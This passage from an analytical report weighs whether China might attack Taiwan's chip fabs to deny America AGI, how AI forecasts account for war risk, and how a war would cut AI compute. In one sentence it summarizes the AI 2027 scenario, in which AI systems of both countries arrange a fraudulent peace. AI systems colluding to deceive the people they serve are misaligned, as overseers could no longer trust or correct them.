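When Copeland compared the chip controls with the 1941 oil embargo, he cited the economist Chen Wenling's call for an invasion. Chen made the remark in a speech at Renmin University in Beijing in late May 2022, when she was chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group that China's top economic planning agency oversees. A nationalistic website posted it on 7 June. According to Taipei Times (2022), she said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan" and, to rebuild supply chains, "we must seize TSMC".

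The quotation is real, and Chen was close enough to the state for it to be taken seriously. But she did not run a ministry or command troops, and no Chinese leader is known to have repeated the idea. Her condition, that China face sanctions like those on Russia, was also strange, because Russia had drawn those sanctions by invading Ukraine, and the likeliest way for China to draw similar ones was to attack Taiwan. Taken literally, her remark was mostly about what China should do with TSMC in a war that had already begun.

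Foreign reports differed in how strongly they presented Chen's speech. AJOT's *Top economist urges China to seize TSMC if US ramps up sanctions*, which carried Bloomberg's story, kept the condition about sanctions in its headline. Tom's Hardware's *"We Must Seize TSMC" Urges Senior Chinese Economist* said China's government had "an intense craving" to control the company, which nothing in the speech establishes. eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions, says economist* suggested more modestly that Chen was warning Washington and answering an American military paper, which had already proposed deterring an invasion by making the destruction of TSMC's fabs automatic if one began.

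She gave the speech, which was about supply chains, six months before ChatGPT appeared. It is some evidence that the seizure motive exists among Chinese experts, but not that AI has strengthened it. Nobody has pointed to a comparable statement from someone of her standing since the AI race began.

### Does the leadership expect AGI soon?

The denial motive depends on Chinese leaders taking American AGI seriously. *Does China care about AGI?* (Kyle Chan, 2026) finds few signs in the main official texts that they do. The government's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once in passing, and the AI Plus plan of August 2025 doesn't refer to it directly. The AI Plus goals are about adoption, such as having AI devices and agents in wide use by 2027, and Chan compares the plan to the 2015 Internet Plus plan, which set similar goals for the internet. When Xi led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, he called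 AI a strategic technology but didn't mention AGI.

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which makes Beijing's statements harder to interpret. The Politburo used the term in 2023, and the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, then explained it as the opposite of AI built for one task. Chan takes this as proof that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. I think the article is more ambiguous, since it also called the technology "strong AI" and said it could generalize the way people do.

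What Beijing means by AGI became less ambiguous in March 2026, when it promised in its new five-year plan to "explore pathways" towards AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan treats AGI separately from general-purpose models, so the term can hardly mean those models here. But the planners left AGI out of the executive summary, and a commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* counted less than half a sentence about it in 140 pages. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything.

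Other analysts think this underrates Beijing's interest in AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued in October 2025 that the leadership sees AGI and the spread of AI through the economy as mutually supporting goals, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. After strong Chinese models in 2026 surprised people who thought China wasn't interested in AGI, The Wire China called that view a misconception. Defense One listed state-run Chinese media among the growing number of voices expecting AGI by 2029, though Chan finds that official statements generally don't express that expectation.

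This dispute matters less for Taiwan than it appears to. A government can want AGI, fund it and put it in a plan without expecting it within a few years or thinking that whoever gets it first will have a permanent advantage. Only those beliefs would make an attack on the fabs look urgent. Milestones that run to 2035 suggest a long project, and most of the Jamestown evidence is consistent with that.

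There is better evidence against the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. Chan found that some people in China think Chinese companies can quickly catch up even if the Americans reach AGI first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a Beijing conference in early 2026 that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical approach once somebody has shown that it works, and gave electric cars as an example. Leaders who agreed with him would see little point in a war to stop the United States from getting there first. AGI may be less like electric cars than Yao assumes, but the risk of war depends on whether Beijing shares his confidence, even if he is wrong.

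Many Chinese scientists have a different idea from American companies of how AGI will come about. The companies mostly expect to reach it by using AI that writes code to speed up AI research. Qian finds that Chinese researchers more often think AI must learn by acting in the physical world, through robots, and that this will take longer. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. On this theory, progress depends more on data from robots and factories and less on compute, so Taiwan's fabs would be a less valuable target. Qian suspects that the chip shortage makes the theory attractive, so Chinese researchers might drop it if they had more chips or if the American approach visibly succeeded.

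Chinese companies' actions are a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from texts. MiniMax, an AI company with a reputation for caring only about business, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has described a system that found more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither used the American term "recursive self-improvement", which means AI improving itself without human help, but the laboratory called its system a "self-evolving closed loop" and Qian thinks both are attempting much the same thing. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk openly about AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu expects superintelligence to follow it. Xi met DeepSeek's founder in 2025, so he has heard from at least one person who believes in AGI.

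Beijing could also fear American AGI without chasing its own. After the Politburo session of April 2025, one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* wrote that there was a growing sense in Beijing that the United States intends to race towards AGI. This is the most worrying evidence about Chinese beliefs, because Washington can create that fear by talking about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and warns that China may feel compelled to join a race if that story takes hold.

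### What Beijing would do if each theory were right

Actions are harder to fake than speeches, particularly when they require sacrifice. Each theory about Beijing's motives implies some behavior that outsiders should be able to see.

| If Beijing... | It would probably... | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| wanted working fabs | keep Chinese chip designers at TSMC and get ready to run its plants | weighed barring those designers from foreign foundries |
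| feared an imminent American AGI | import every good accelerator it could, pool the country's compute and stop publishing its best models | held back Nvidia's H200s, left compute with companies and promoted open models |
| thought time was running out | hurry the PLA and prepare the public for war | purged senior officers, courted Taiwan's opposition and promised peaceful reunification |
| cared mainly about the political dispute | react to arms sales, official visits and talk of independence | done so repeatedly |

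In February 2026, Chan proposed three signals for judging whether China is racing to build AGI. They still suggest that it isn't, but the evidence from one has weakened. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference in July, notes that Xi again praised open-source AI, while news reports said Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced Chinese models. Laboratory leaders at the conference said the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. If it starts pressing them, the reason could be commercial, but one of Chan's three signals will have changed.

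Chinese chipmakers have recruited engineers from Taiwan for years, but this is weak evidence for or against a motive to seize Taiwan's fabs. China would want these engineers whether it hoped to run captured fabs or only to improve its own.

Beijing's actions fit the political dispute over Taiwan most closely. In April 2026 Xi received the chairwoman of Taiwan's Beijing-friendly opposition party, the first such meeting in a decade, and weeks later China got three African countries to close their airspace to the plane of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. These are the moves of a government that still hopes to change Taiwan's politics. The large drills of 2022 and 2025 also followed a visit and an arms sale, respectively. No large drill is known to have followed a new chip rule or the release of a powerful American model.

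The most telling evidence may be a threat that Beijing has not made. If it wanted to stop an American AGI by destroying TSMC, the easiest first step would be to warn Washington, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Beijing has used threats of this kind over rare earths, but it is not known to have told the Americans that a race to superintelligence would put the fabs at risk. Chinese leaders may not think in these terms, or they may fear that a warning would push chip production out of Taiwan faster. The second explanation is plausible, so the missing threat weakens the denial theory without refuting it.

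An example with invented numbers shows why actions should count for more than silence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent belief that fear of American AGI is pushing Beijing towards war. A Beijing in that state of mind would keep quiet about it 80 percent of the time, and any other Beijing would say nothing of the kind 95 percent of the time. Hearing nothing then lowers the analyst's belief only to

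*(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6 percent*

Suppose a fearful Beijing would turn away good accelerators 20 percent of the time, while any other Beijing, with an industry to protect, would do so 60 percent of the time. Seeing Beijing turn them away would then lower the probability that it is fearful from 8.6 to about 3 percent. A reader who thinks a fearful Beijing would be just as likely to turn the chips away, because it distrusts American hardware or is planning for a cutoff, should leave the probability at 8.6 percent.

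### How much outsiders can know

Only a handful of people would take part in a decision on war. Foreign diplomats say that access to officials in Beijing has become harder under Xi, according to Asia Financial. The scholar Wu Xinbo has advised the Foreign Ministry, but nothing suggests that he knows what the Central Military Commission discusses. Scholars like him sometimes know only what the government wants foreigners to hear.

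The evidence also describes the past. Xi defended his zero-COVID policy at the party congress of October 2022, and by 7 December the government had abandoned most of it. The leadership could change its mind about AGI just as fast, for instance after an American system publicly did something that made scepticism hard to sustain. The American policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, thinks a late change of mind would be especially dangerous, because a country that starts late has to pay more to catch up.

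Some of the visible signs would change faster than others. Beijing could let the accelerators waiting in Hong Kong into the mainland within days and order companies to stop publishing models almost as quickly. An invasion fleet takes far longer to assemble, and satellites would probably detect it. A blockade needs less preparation than an invasion, and Chinese ships and aircraft already operate around Taiwan every day, so a blockade is the kind of attack that could follow a sudden change of mind in Beijing with the least warning.

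## How do forecasts of AI progress treat a war over Taiwan?

AI forecasters mostly extend trends in compute and software, which a war over Taiwan would break by stopping the supply of chips. Some leave the war out, others treat it as an outside event that might interrupt progress, and a few write scenarios in which the AI race itself brings Beijing close to attacking.

### Forecasts without a war

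In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, reaches superintelligence in December 2027. The research group METR found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that, and the story's early dates rest partly on this trend. The forecasters then adjusted by judgment for things outside their model, which moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder to 2030. This adjustment can allow for war, but a reader can't tell by how much.

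The anonymous *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that the project's later "all-things-considered" forecasts never mention a conflict. It accepts that a model can reasonably leave out outside shocks, but argues that forecasters should say when they have done so and estimate how likely those shocks are.

Crowd forecasts have a similar problem. People who predict a date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus can allow for a war that would delay it, but the median date doesn't show how many did. Metaculus asks about Taiwan in separate questions, and in May 2023 its forecasters gave a 29 percent chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 and a 35 percent chance of a blockade. Epoch AI's estimate of each economy's exposure to a chip shock, described earlier, covers the damage from a shock, not its likelihood.

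Specialists on Taiwan can say just as little about AI. Chanu and Clark (2025), in *The 2027 PLA Centenary Celebration*, judged an invasion by 2027 unlikely and listed some events that would change their minds: a political crisis inside the Communist Party, a pro-independence movement in Taiwan's 2028 election campaign, and a Taiwanese decision to join AUKUS, the defense pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. They did not list an American breakthrough in AI.

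### War as one factor in ten

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) includes an explicit probability for war. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which is a much higher bar than the definition of AGI used in the rest of this report. They listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the chances.

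| Condition for transformative AGI by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for a human's work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
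| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The forecast's 70 percent chance that war does not derail transformative AGI comes from two guesses. The first is a 40 percent chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042, with most of that risk coming from a war over Taiwan. The second is a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplied together, they give a 30 percent chance of derailment.

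Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had no expertise in war and relied on other people's forecasts. In July 2021, the median forecast of six superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) was a 14 percent chance of a China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. At the same rate, the chance over 15 years is 36 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used polls in which 6 to 11 percent of international relations experts expected China to use force within a year. They treated these shares as yearly probabilities and got a 71 percent chance of conflict over 15 years. This is a mistake, or at best a very loose approximation, because the share of experts who expect a war doesn't show how likely the others think it is. If 8 percent expect one, the other 92 percent may think it nearly impossible or only slightly less likely than not.

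They favored the lower forecasts, roughly 30 percent for an attack on Taiwan and 10 percent for a global war. They then raised the chance of either war to 40 percent because they thought progress towards AGI would give rivals more reason to fight and better weapons. They called this adjustment substantial, but it may have been tiny, depending on how much the two forecasts overlap. If any global war would start over Taiwan, the 30 percent already includes the 10, and AI added 10 points. If the two wars would never happen together, the total was already 40 percent and AI added nothing.

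War also affects the forecast's conclusion less than it seems to. Ruling out war would raise the final probability from 0.4 to 0.57 percent. The forecast's 16 percent chance that running costs will be low enough reduces the result much more.

The strongest objection to their war estimate concerns timing, and they raised it themselves. They assumed that if transformative AGI comes before 2043, it will probably come in the last five years, which leaves many years in which a war could derail it. They wrote that anyone who expects it within five or ten years should cut the chance of derailment substantially. A 40 percent chance of war over about 19 and a half years is equivalent to 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, if AGI arrives ten years after the essay, the chance of a severe war before then falls to 23 percent, and the table's 70 percent chance that war doesn't derail AGI rises to about 83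 percent.

A reader objected that Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind TSMC, so losing Taiwan might not be decisive. The two forecasters replied that AGI was feasible without TSMC, but that finding and adapting other factories would take a few years. That delay matters a great deal if AGI would otherwise arrive just before the forecast's deadline.

### War as something the race causes

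In *AI 2027*, Taiwan becomes a target because of America's lead in compute. China steals the weights of an OpenBrain model in February 2027, Washington retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent. Chinese leaders learn that their AI research is falling further behind. Doves in Beijing want to steal another model, and hawks want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

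They don't attack, at least in the ending where the companies keep racing. Beijing offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, the Americans refuse because they are winning, and the two countries' AI systems later arrange a fraudulent peace between them. So the scenario contains the denial motive but no war over Taiwan. (In a footnote Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow for trouble that AI didn't cause, suggesting that the White House's most urgent problem in early 2027 might be an arms buildup around the island.)

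Beijing's restraint makes sense within the scenario. By August 2027 OpenBrain is four months from superintelligence, and its data centers are already full of chips. Destroying TSMC that late would be nearly useless, as the previous examples showed. An effective strike would have had to come a year or two earlier, when China's leaders in the story were only starting to take AI seriously.

Some readers of these forecasts have written their own versions that include a war. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China invades in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had planned, and the United States stays out. TSMC's engineers wreck their own factory, which ruins China's hope of leading in compute. No invasion had happened by early December 2026, but the scenario illustrates a possibility, so one missed date is only weak evidence against the mechanism it describes.

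*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* adds a March 2026 invasion to a small simulation based on *AI 2027*. Each side's monthly progress equals the square root of its compute, so a country with a quarter of its rival's compute advances half as fast. The American companies merge as soon as the invasion begins, which multiplies the leader's compute by 2.5, but they get far fewer new chips. The United States keeps its lead unless China steals OpenBrain's model, in which case the lead lasts only three months. Both results are rough because the square root makes compute matter less than many AI researchers think it does.

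These exercises are relevant to a gap in the compute forecast of *AI 2027*. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Daniel Kokotajlo's team to revise that forecast, because China could roughly match the United States in compute by cutting off its supply of chips from Taiwan. Neither country would then have a lead that gave it time to make its AI safe.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement. The plan would have to survive the dispute over Taiwan for more than a decade. If the chance of war were 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one war from 2027 through 2039 would be about 23 percent. The deal might well lower the yearly chance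 by calming relations, but it wouldn't settle who governs the island.

### The case that war comes first

A post about Taiwan war timelines appeared around the beginning of 2026, after some AI forecasters had moved their forecast dates into the 2030s. The post argues that it was fair to ignore a war unrelated to AI while people expected an AI takeoff in 2027, because there was little time for one. With AGI perhaps five or ten years off, there is a lot of time for such a war. Apart from AI, China is building special barges for landing troops and practicing with civilian ferries. Xi is in his seventies and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, and China's slowing growth and aging population could persuade him that its position will get worse.

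At that time, bettors on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37 percent chance before 2030. The author thought 22 percent a little high and had bet against it. Blockades apparently don't count towards either figure, and bettors on other markets gave a higher chance of a more limited conflict.

Kokotajlo replied that the post misrepresented the AI Futures Project's new model. The post's author had used Lifland's median settings, which put an automated coder (roughly, AI that can do an AI company's programming) in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. After Kokotajlo posted a graph of his and Lifland's timelines, the author changed the text to say that *some* of the forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s. The author also conceded that even a median in the early 2030s leaves a 50% chance that superintelligence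 arrives sooner.

The correction doesn't defeat the argument, because another commenter calculated that the two men's forecasts put the chance of an automated coder before January 2028 at no more than 27 percent. Manifold gives a similar chance, 22 percent, of an invasion of Taiwan over the same period. A forecaster who accepted both numbers would have to take a war as seriously as the possibility of an automated coder.

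In another reply, a reader complained that people who predict an invasion seldom consider what Taiwan might do to prevent it, such as reviving the secret nuclear weapons program it ran until the late 1980s. Someone else answered that trying this would make war highly probable. Either way, the chance of war could change sharply for reasons an AI forecaster wouldn't be watching.

### Working out which comes first

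Call the yearly chance of war *h* and the yearly chance of AGI *g*, and suppose both stay constant. A year in which neither happens changes nothing, so only the year in which one of them finally happens matters. Ignoring the small chance that both happen in the same year, the chance that war comes first is

*h ÷ (h + g)*

With *h* at 2 percent and *g* at 10 percent, this is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 percent. A *g* of 10 percent means an even chance of AGI within about six and a half years.

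The Manifold forecast gives the most usable current value of *h*. Its 37 percent chance over the four years from 2026 through 2029 works out to about 11 percent a year. The superforecasters' 14 percent over five years works out to only 3 percent a year, and that period ended in July 2026 without such a conflict.

| Yearly chance of war | AGI at 5% a year | AGI at 10% a year | AGI at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
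| 2% | 29% | 17% | 9% |
| 3% (superforecasters, 2021) | 38% | 23% | 13% |
| 11% (Manifold, around the start of 2026) | 69% | 52% | 35% |

At an 11 percent chance of war each year, war is more likely than not to come before AGI unless AGI is quite close. That figure is probably too high. US officials told Reuters in the autumn that an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely, and bettors using play money have little reason to correct a wrong price. The absence of war in 2026 is poor evidence either way, since an 11 percent chance of war still leaves an 89 percent chance of peace.

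The probability of a blockade or an invasion would be higher than that of an invasion alone, and a blockade could also stop chip shipments. Chanu and Clark thought a likely scenario was a "quarantine" (limited interference with ships bound for Taiwan) followed by a blockade, but they gave no probability. Octagon AI's *Will the US issue a Level 4 travel advisory for Taiwan?* reports that in spring 2026 a prediction market showed a 38 percent chance that, before 2028, Washington would warn Americans not to travel to Taiwan. That market was small, and a government can issue such a warning in a crisis that never becomes a war.

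Leaving war out of AI forecasts shifts their dates only slightly if *h*, the yearly chance of war, is low. A forecast made at the start of 2026 with a median of 2034 for superintelligence is equivalent to a constant chance of about 8 percent a year of reaching it. If that forecast assumed peace, adding a 2 percent yearly chance of a war that delays AI for a long time would make the median about one year later. If the yearly chance of such a war were 11 percent, the chance of reaching superintelligence before the war would stay below one half.

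### When the chance of war rises near AGI

The formula treats war and AGI as unconnected, but several of the arguments about Beijing imply that war becomes more likely as AGI approaches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI will arrive on a fixed date unless war comes first, and that the yearly chance of war is 2 percent until the last two years, when fear of AGI raises it to 8 percent.

| AGI due in | War first, with a steady 2% | War first, with 8% in the last two years |
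|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 15% |
| 7 years | 13% | 23% |
| 20 years | 33% | 41% |

The gap between the columns is the risk added by the AI race, and it hardly depends on when AGI comes: it is 11 points in the top row and 8 in the bottom one. But AI's share of the total risk of war before AGI arrives falls from about three quarters if AGI is two years away to about a fifth if it is 20 years away, with the old dispute accounting for the rest. This explains much of the disagreement over whether AI will decide if there is a war or barely matter, since the two sides often have different dates for AGI in mind. The race could also lower the risk near AGI, for instance by making Washington more willing to fight, and then the right-hand column would have the smaller numbers.

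### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying together the chance of AGI by a given date and the chance of peace until then understates the chance that AGI arrives by that date and before any war. The product leaves out futures in which AGI arrives in, say, 2031 and war breaks out in 2038. If the yearly chance of AGI, *g*, is 10 percent and the yearly chance of war, *h*, is 2 percent, the chance of AGI at some point from 2026 to 2042 is 83 percent and the chance of peace throughout is 71 percent. Their product is 59 percent, but the chance that AGI arrives in those years and before any war is about 74 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided most of this error by assuming a late AGI and by allowing that some wars would come too late to matter.

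A second error is counting the same risk twice. Their table includes a 46 percent chance that chip production grows enough and a separate 70 percent chance that war doesn't derail progress. If part of the doubt about chip production is a fear of losing Taiwan, multiplying the two lowers the forecast twice for the same risk. They said that each figure was conditional on the earlier ones, and they conceded that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It is doubtful that anyone can keep seven earlier assumptions in mind while estimating the eighth probability.

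Using an average value of *g*, the yearly chance of AGI, understates the chance that a war over Taiwan will come first. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, where *g* is 20 percent, or a slow one, where it is 2 percent. The yearly chance of war is 2 percent on both. War comes first 9 percent of the time on the fast path and 50 percent of the time on the slow one, for an average of about 30 percent. Using the average *g* of 11 percent instead gives a 15 percent chance that war comes first. The understatement grows as the possible values of *g* get further apart.

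## What would a war over Taiwan do to frontier AI and AI safety?

A war that shut down Taiwan's fabs would slow frontier AI over months and years instead of stopping it overnight, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. How much it slowed would depend mainly on how quickly factories elsewhere could replace Taiwan's output.

### The first months

AI companies own many chips that they haven't switched on yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, of which only 12 to 16 million were running. The rest were in transit to data centers or waiting to be installed. If Taiwan had stopped exporting chips then, the world's working compute could still have grown by 25 to 67 percent. The true figure would have been lower, because chipmakers sometimes count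 a chip as sold once it reaches a server builder, and Taiwanese companies build most AI servers.

Chips still in production would be stuck on the island. Epoch AI's analysis of chip supply assumes this stage takes eight weeks. On the rough figures given earlier, American companies are adding about 19 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so eight weeks of production is about 3 million.

A three-month blockade that left the fabs undamaged would cause at least a three-month gap in deliveries, but data centers wouldn't run short until they had used up the chips already on their way. Some companies could then shorten the gap by installing chips faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025.

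Prices would rise much sooner, because buyers would see the shortage coming. The market was already tight in early 2026, when the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If buyers got half the compute they had planned for but spent the same total, the price per hour would double.

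But many buyers would also be poorer. A 2022 industry study projected that a severe disruption of Taiwan's chip exports would shrink the American economy by 11 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook and Lisa Su*. In a depression, investors might stop funding AI companies that lose money, and those companies would have to give up chips they were renting. Some frontier developers could therefore run short of cash before they ran short of chips.

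Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would decide who got most of the remaining compute, since they owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, partly from companies that build competing models. Google, for example, would have to choose between its own AI lab and its cloud customers.

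Washington would probably not leave these choices to the companies for long. The Defense Production Act already lets the president make firms fill government orders first, and because compute has so few owners, officials could redirect a lot of it quickly. They might give it to the armed forces or to a single frontier AI project. They might also protect the cloud services that banks and hospitals use, which would leave less compute for AI.

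### What a fifth of the usual supply would mean

Suppose the world's AI compute triples in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. A stock of 100 units would then gain 200. If war cut the new supply to a fifth, the stock would gain only 40 and reach 140 units instead of 300.

Growth in compute capacity has slowed a little since 2025. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at 2.6 times a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. The 2.6 and 2.5 figures are consistent, because if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too.

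In a normal year, a stock of 100 units would grow 2.6 times, gaining 160. With a fifth of that supply, it would gain 32 units and grow only 1.32 times. The table keeps supply at 32 units a year for as long as the war and its damage last.

| Time since supply fell | Compute without a war | Compute with a fifth of the supply | War as a share of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100% |
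| 1 year | 260 | 132 | 51% |
| 3 years | 1,760 | 196 | 11% |
| 5 years | 11,900 | 260 | 2% |

After five years of war, the world would have as much compute as it would have had after one year of peace. The last row exaggerates the loss, though, because peacetime growth couldn't stay that fast for five years. AI chips give buyers about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so for compute to grow 2.6 times a year, spending has to double every year. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Five doublings would take it to about $32 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy.

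It is also optimistic to assume that American companies would get a fifth of their usual supply, because they would lose an estimated 85 to 100 percent of their new compute. Their total compute would grow by at most 24 percent in the first year.

A war would hurt the training of larger models most. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. The leading companies could continue that growth temporarily by taking compute from everyone else, since OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If Washington gave them all the compute in the United States, roughly 72 percent of the world's, their supply would increase about fourfold. That would support about one more year of growth at the recent pace, and it could be done only once.

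A training run ten times larger than today's would normally be possible in about a year and a half. With a fourfold increase from reallocation and the slow wartime growth shown in the table, it would take about five years. Companies could get there sooner by letting each run last longer, but that would leave fewer chips free for anything else.

Old chips would also stay in service longer. Leading chips drop out of frontier training a median of 3.9 years after release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. With few newer chips to buy, companies would probably keep using the old ones until they broke.

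Research needs compute too, because researchers test ideas for better algorithms by training many smaller models. OpenAI's researchers also rely increasingly on AI agents that write code. Their spending on these agents has been doubling about every month, and the agents run on the same scarce chips. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in the small simulation based on *AI 2027* described earlier, then after one year of war research would run at 71 percent of the speed it would have had in peace, and after three years at about a third. The slowdown would be worse if experiments are informative only when they are nearly as large as a frontier model.

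The earlier estimate of how much time Beijing would gain from an attack assumed that algorithms would keep improving at full speed. If they improved at 70 percent of that speed and AGI were otherwise two years away, the delay would grow from two years to a little more than three. But scarcity might push researchers towards more efficient methods, as it did at DeepSeek, and so shorten the delay.

### How long replacement would take

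Published estimates of the time needed to replace Taiwan's chips range from under two years to 15. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a 2022 discussion which predicted that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Study identifies benefits and vulnerabilities of global semiconductor supply chain* estimates that building enough capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion if Taiwan's foundries closed permanently. The US-Taiwan Business Council and Project 2049 Institute thought it "nearly impossible" to replace Taiwan's chips even over several years. Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026), an investment site's article and a weak source, claims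 that no country could replace them in under five years.

These estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Another company might match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still have only a small fraction of its capacity. Replacing all of Taiwan's foundries is a larger task, and replacing the materials and parts that Taiwan supplies to fabs in other countries is even larger. If Samsung's and Intel's fabs can't run without those supplies, production outside Taiwan would also fall, which explains the pessimistic estimate of 15 years.

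The 2022 prediction is also out of date. Besides its Arizona fabs, TSMC plans to make more advanced chips in Japan, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). But Apple and other large companies did not order substantially more American-made chips after a secret government briefing in July 2023 about the danger to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel and Samsung lost out on federal subsidies because they couldn't find enough customers for new American fabs.

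Money is no longer the main obstacle, since $350 billion is about four months of the AI industry's current spending. Machines and people are harder to find. In a study of Taiwan's options in an invasion, written for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason estimate that TSMC has half of all the machines ASML has made. If a war destroyed them, ASML would have to replace them while also supplying every new fab elsewhere.

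TSMC's engineers know things about running these processes that nobody has written down. Yadav and Reason thought Taiwan was unlikely to be able to evacuate the most important of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees, probably to Japan or South Korea, because officials would have to identify the irreplaceable people in time and Taiwan's forces would have to hold out long enough to get them away. A successful evacuation would speed up production elsewhere, but it would slow down Taiwan's own fabs if Taiwan won the war, and some of the engineers might never return.

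The damage would depend on how the fabs stopped working. Yadav and Reason found it more credible that Taiwan would sabotage key equipment than demolish its factories. Engineers could contaminate the optics of lithography machines or spoil the photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. If Taiwan survived, it could repair such damage much faster than it could build new fabs.

A war could also cut off the supply of memory from South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators, and an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* argued that an invasion would take South Korean chipmakers out of contention as well. Plants in Arizona could then make processors but would have too little memory to turn them into finished accelerators. Advanced packaging should be easier to replace than processors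 or memory. TSMC raised its packaging capacity about fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But TSMC had its own staff and suppliers, which a company starting again in Arizona might not.

AI chips would probably recover sooner than the rest of the industry, because AI companies could outbid carmakers and phone makers for any remaining advanced capacity. But Nvidia designs its accelerators for TSMC's processes and would have to redesign them for Intel's or Samsung's. A partial recovery in two or three years looks plausible if South Korea stays out of the war, but a full one would probably take five years or more.

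### Who would come out ahead

American companies would enter a war with far more chips than Chinese companies. By the end of 2026, the United States would have about 33 million H100-equivalents and China about 3.4 million, a ratio of nearly ten to one. These figures apply the shares given earlier to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, then add the estimates for 2026.

In the table, the war starts at that point. In the first year, the United States adds 2.9 million, which is 15 percent of its 2026 supply, and China adds 1.06 million from its own fabs. The growth rates for later years are invented.

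| What happens to the fabs | US-to-China ratio after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries raise output by half each year | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
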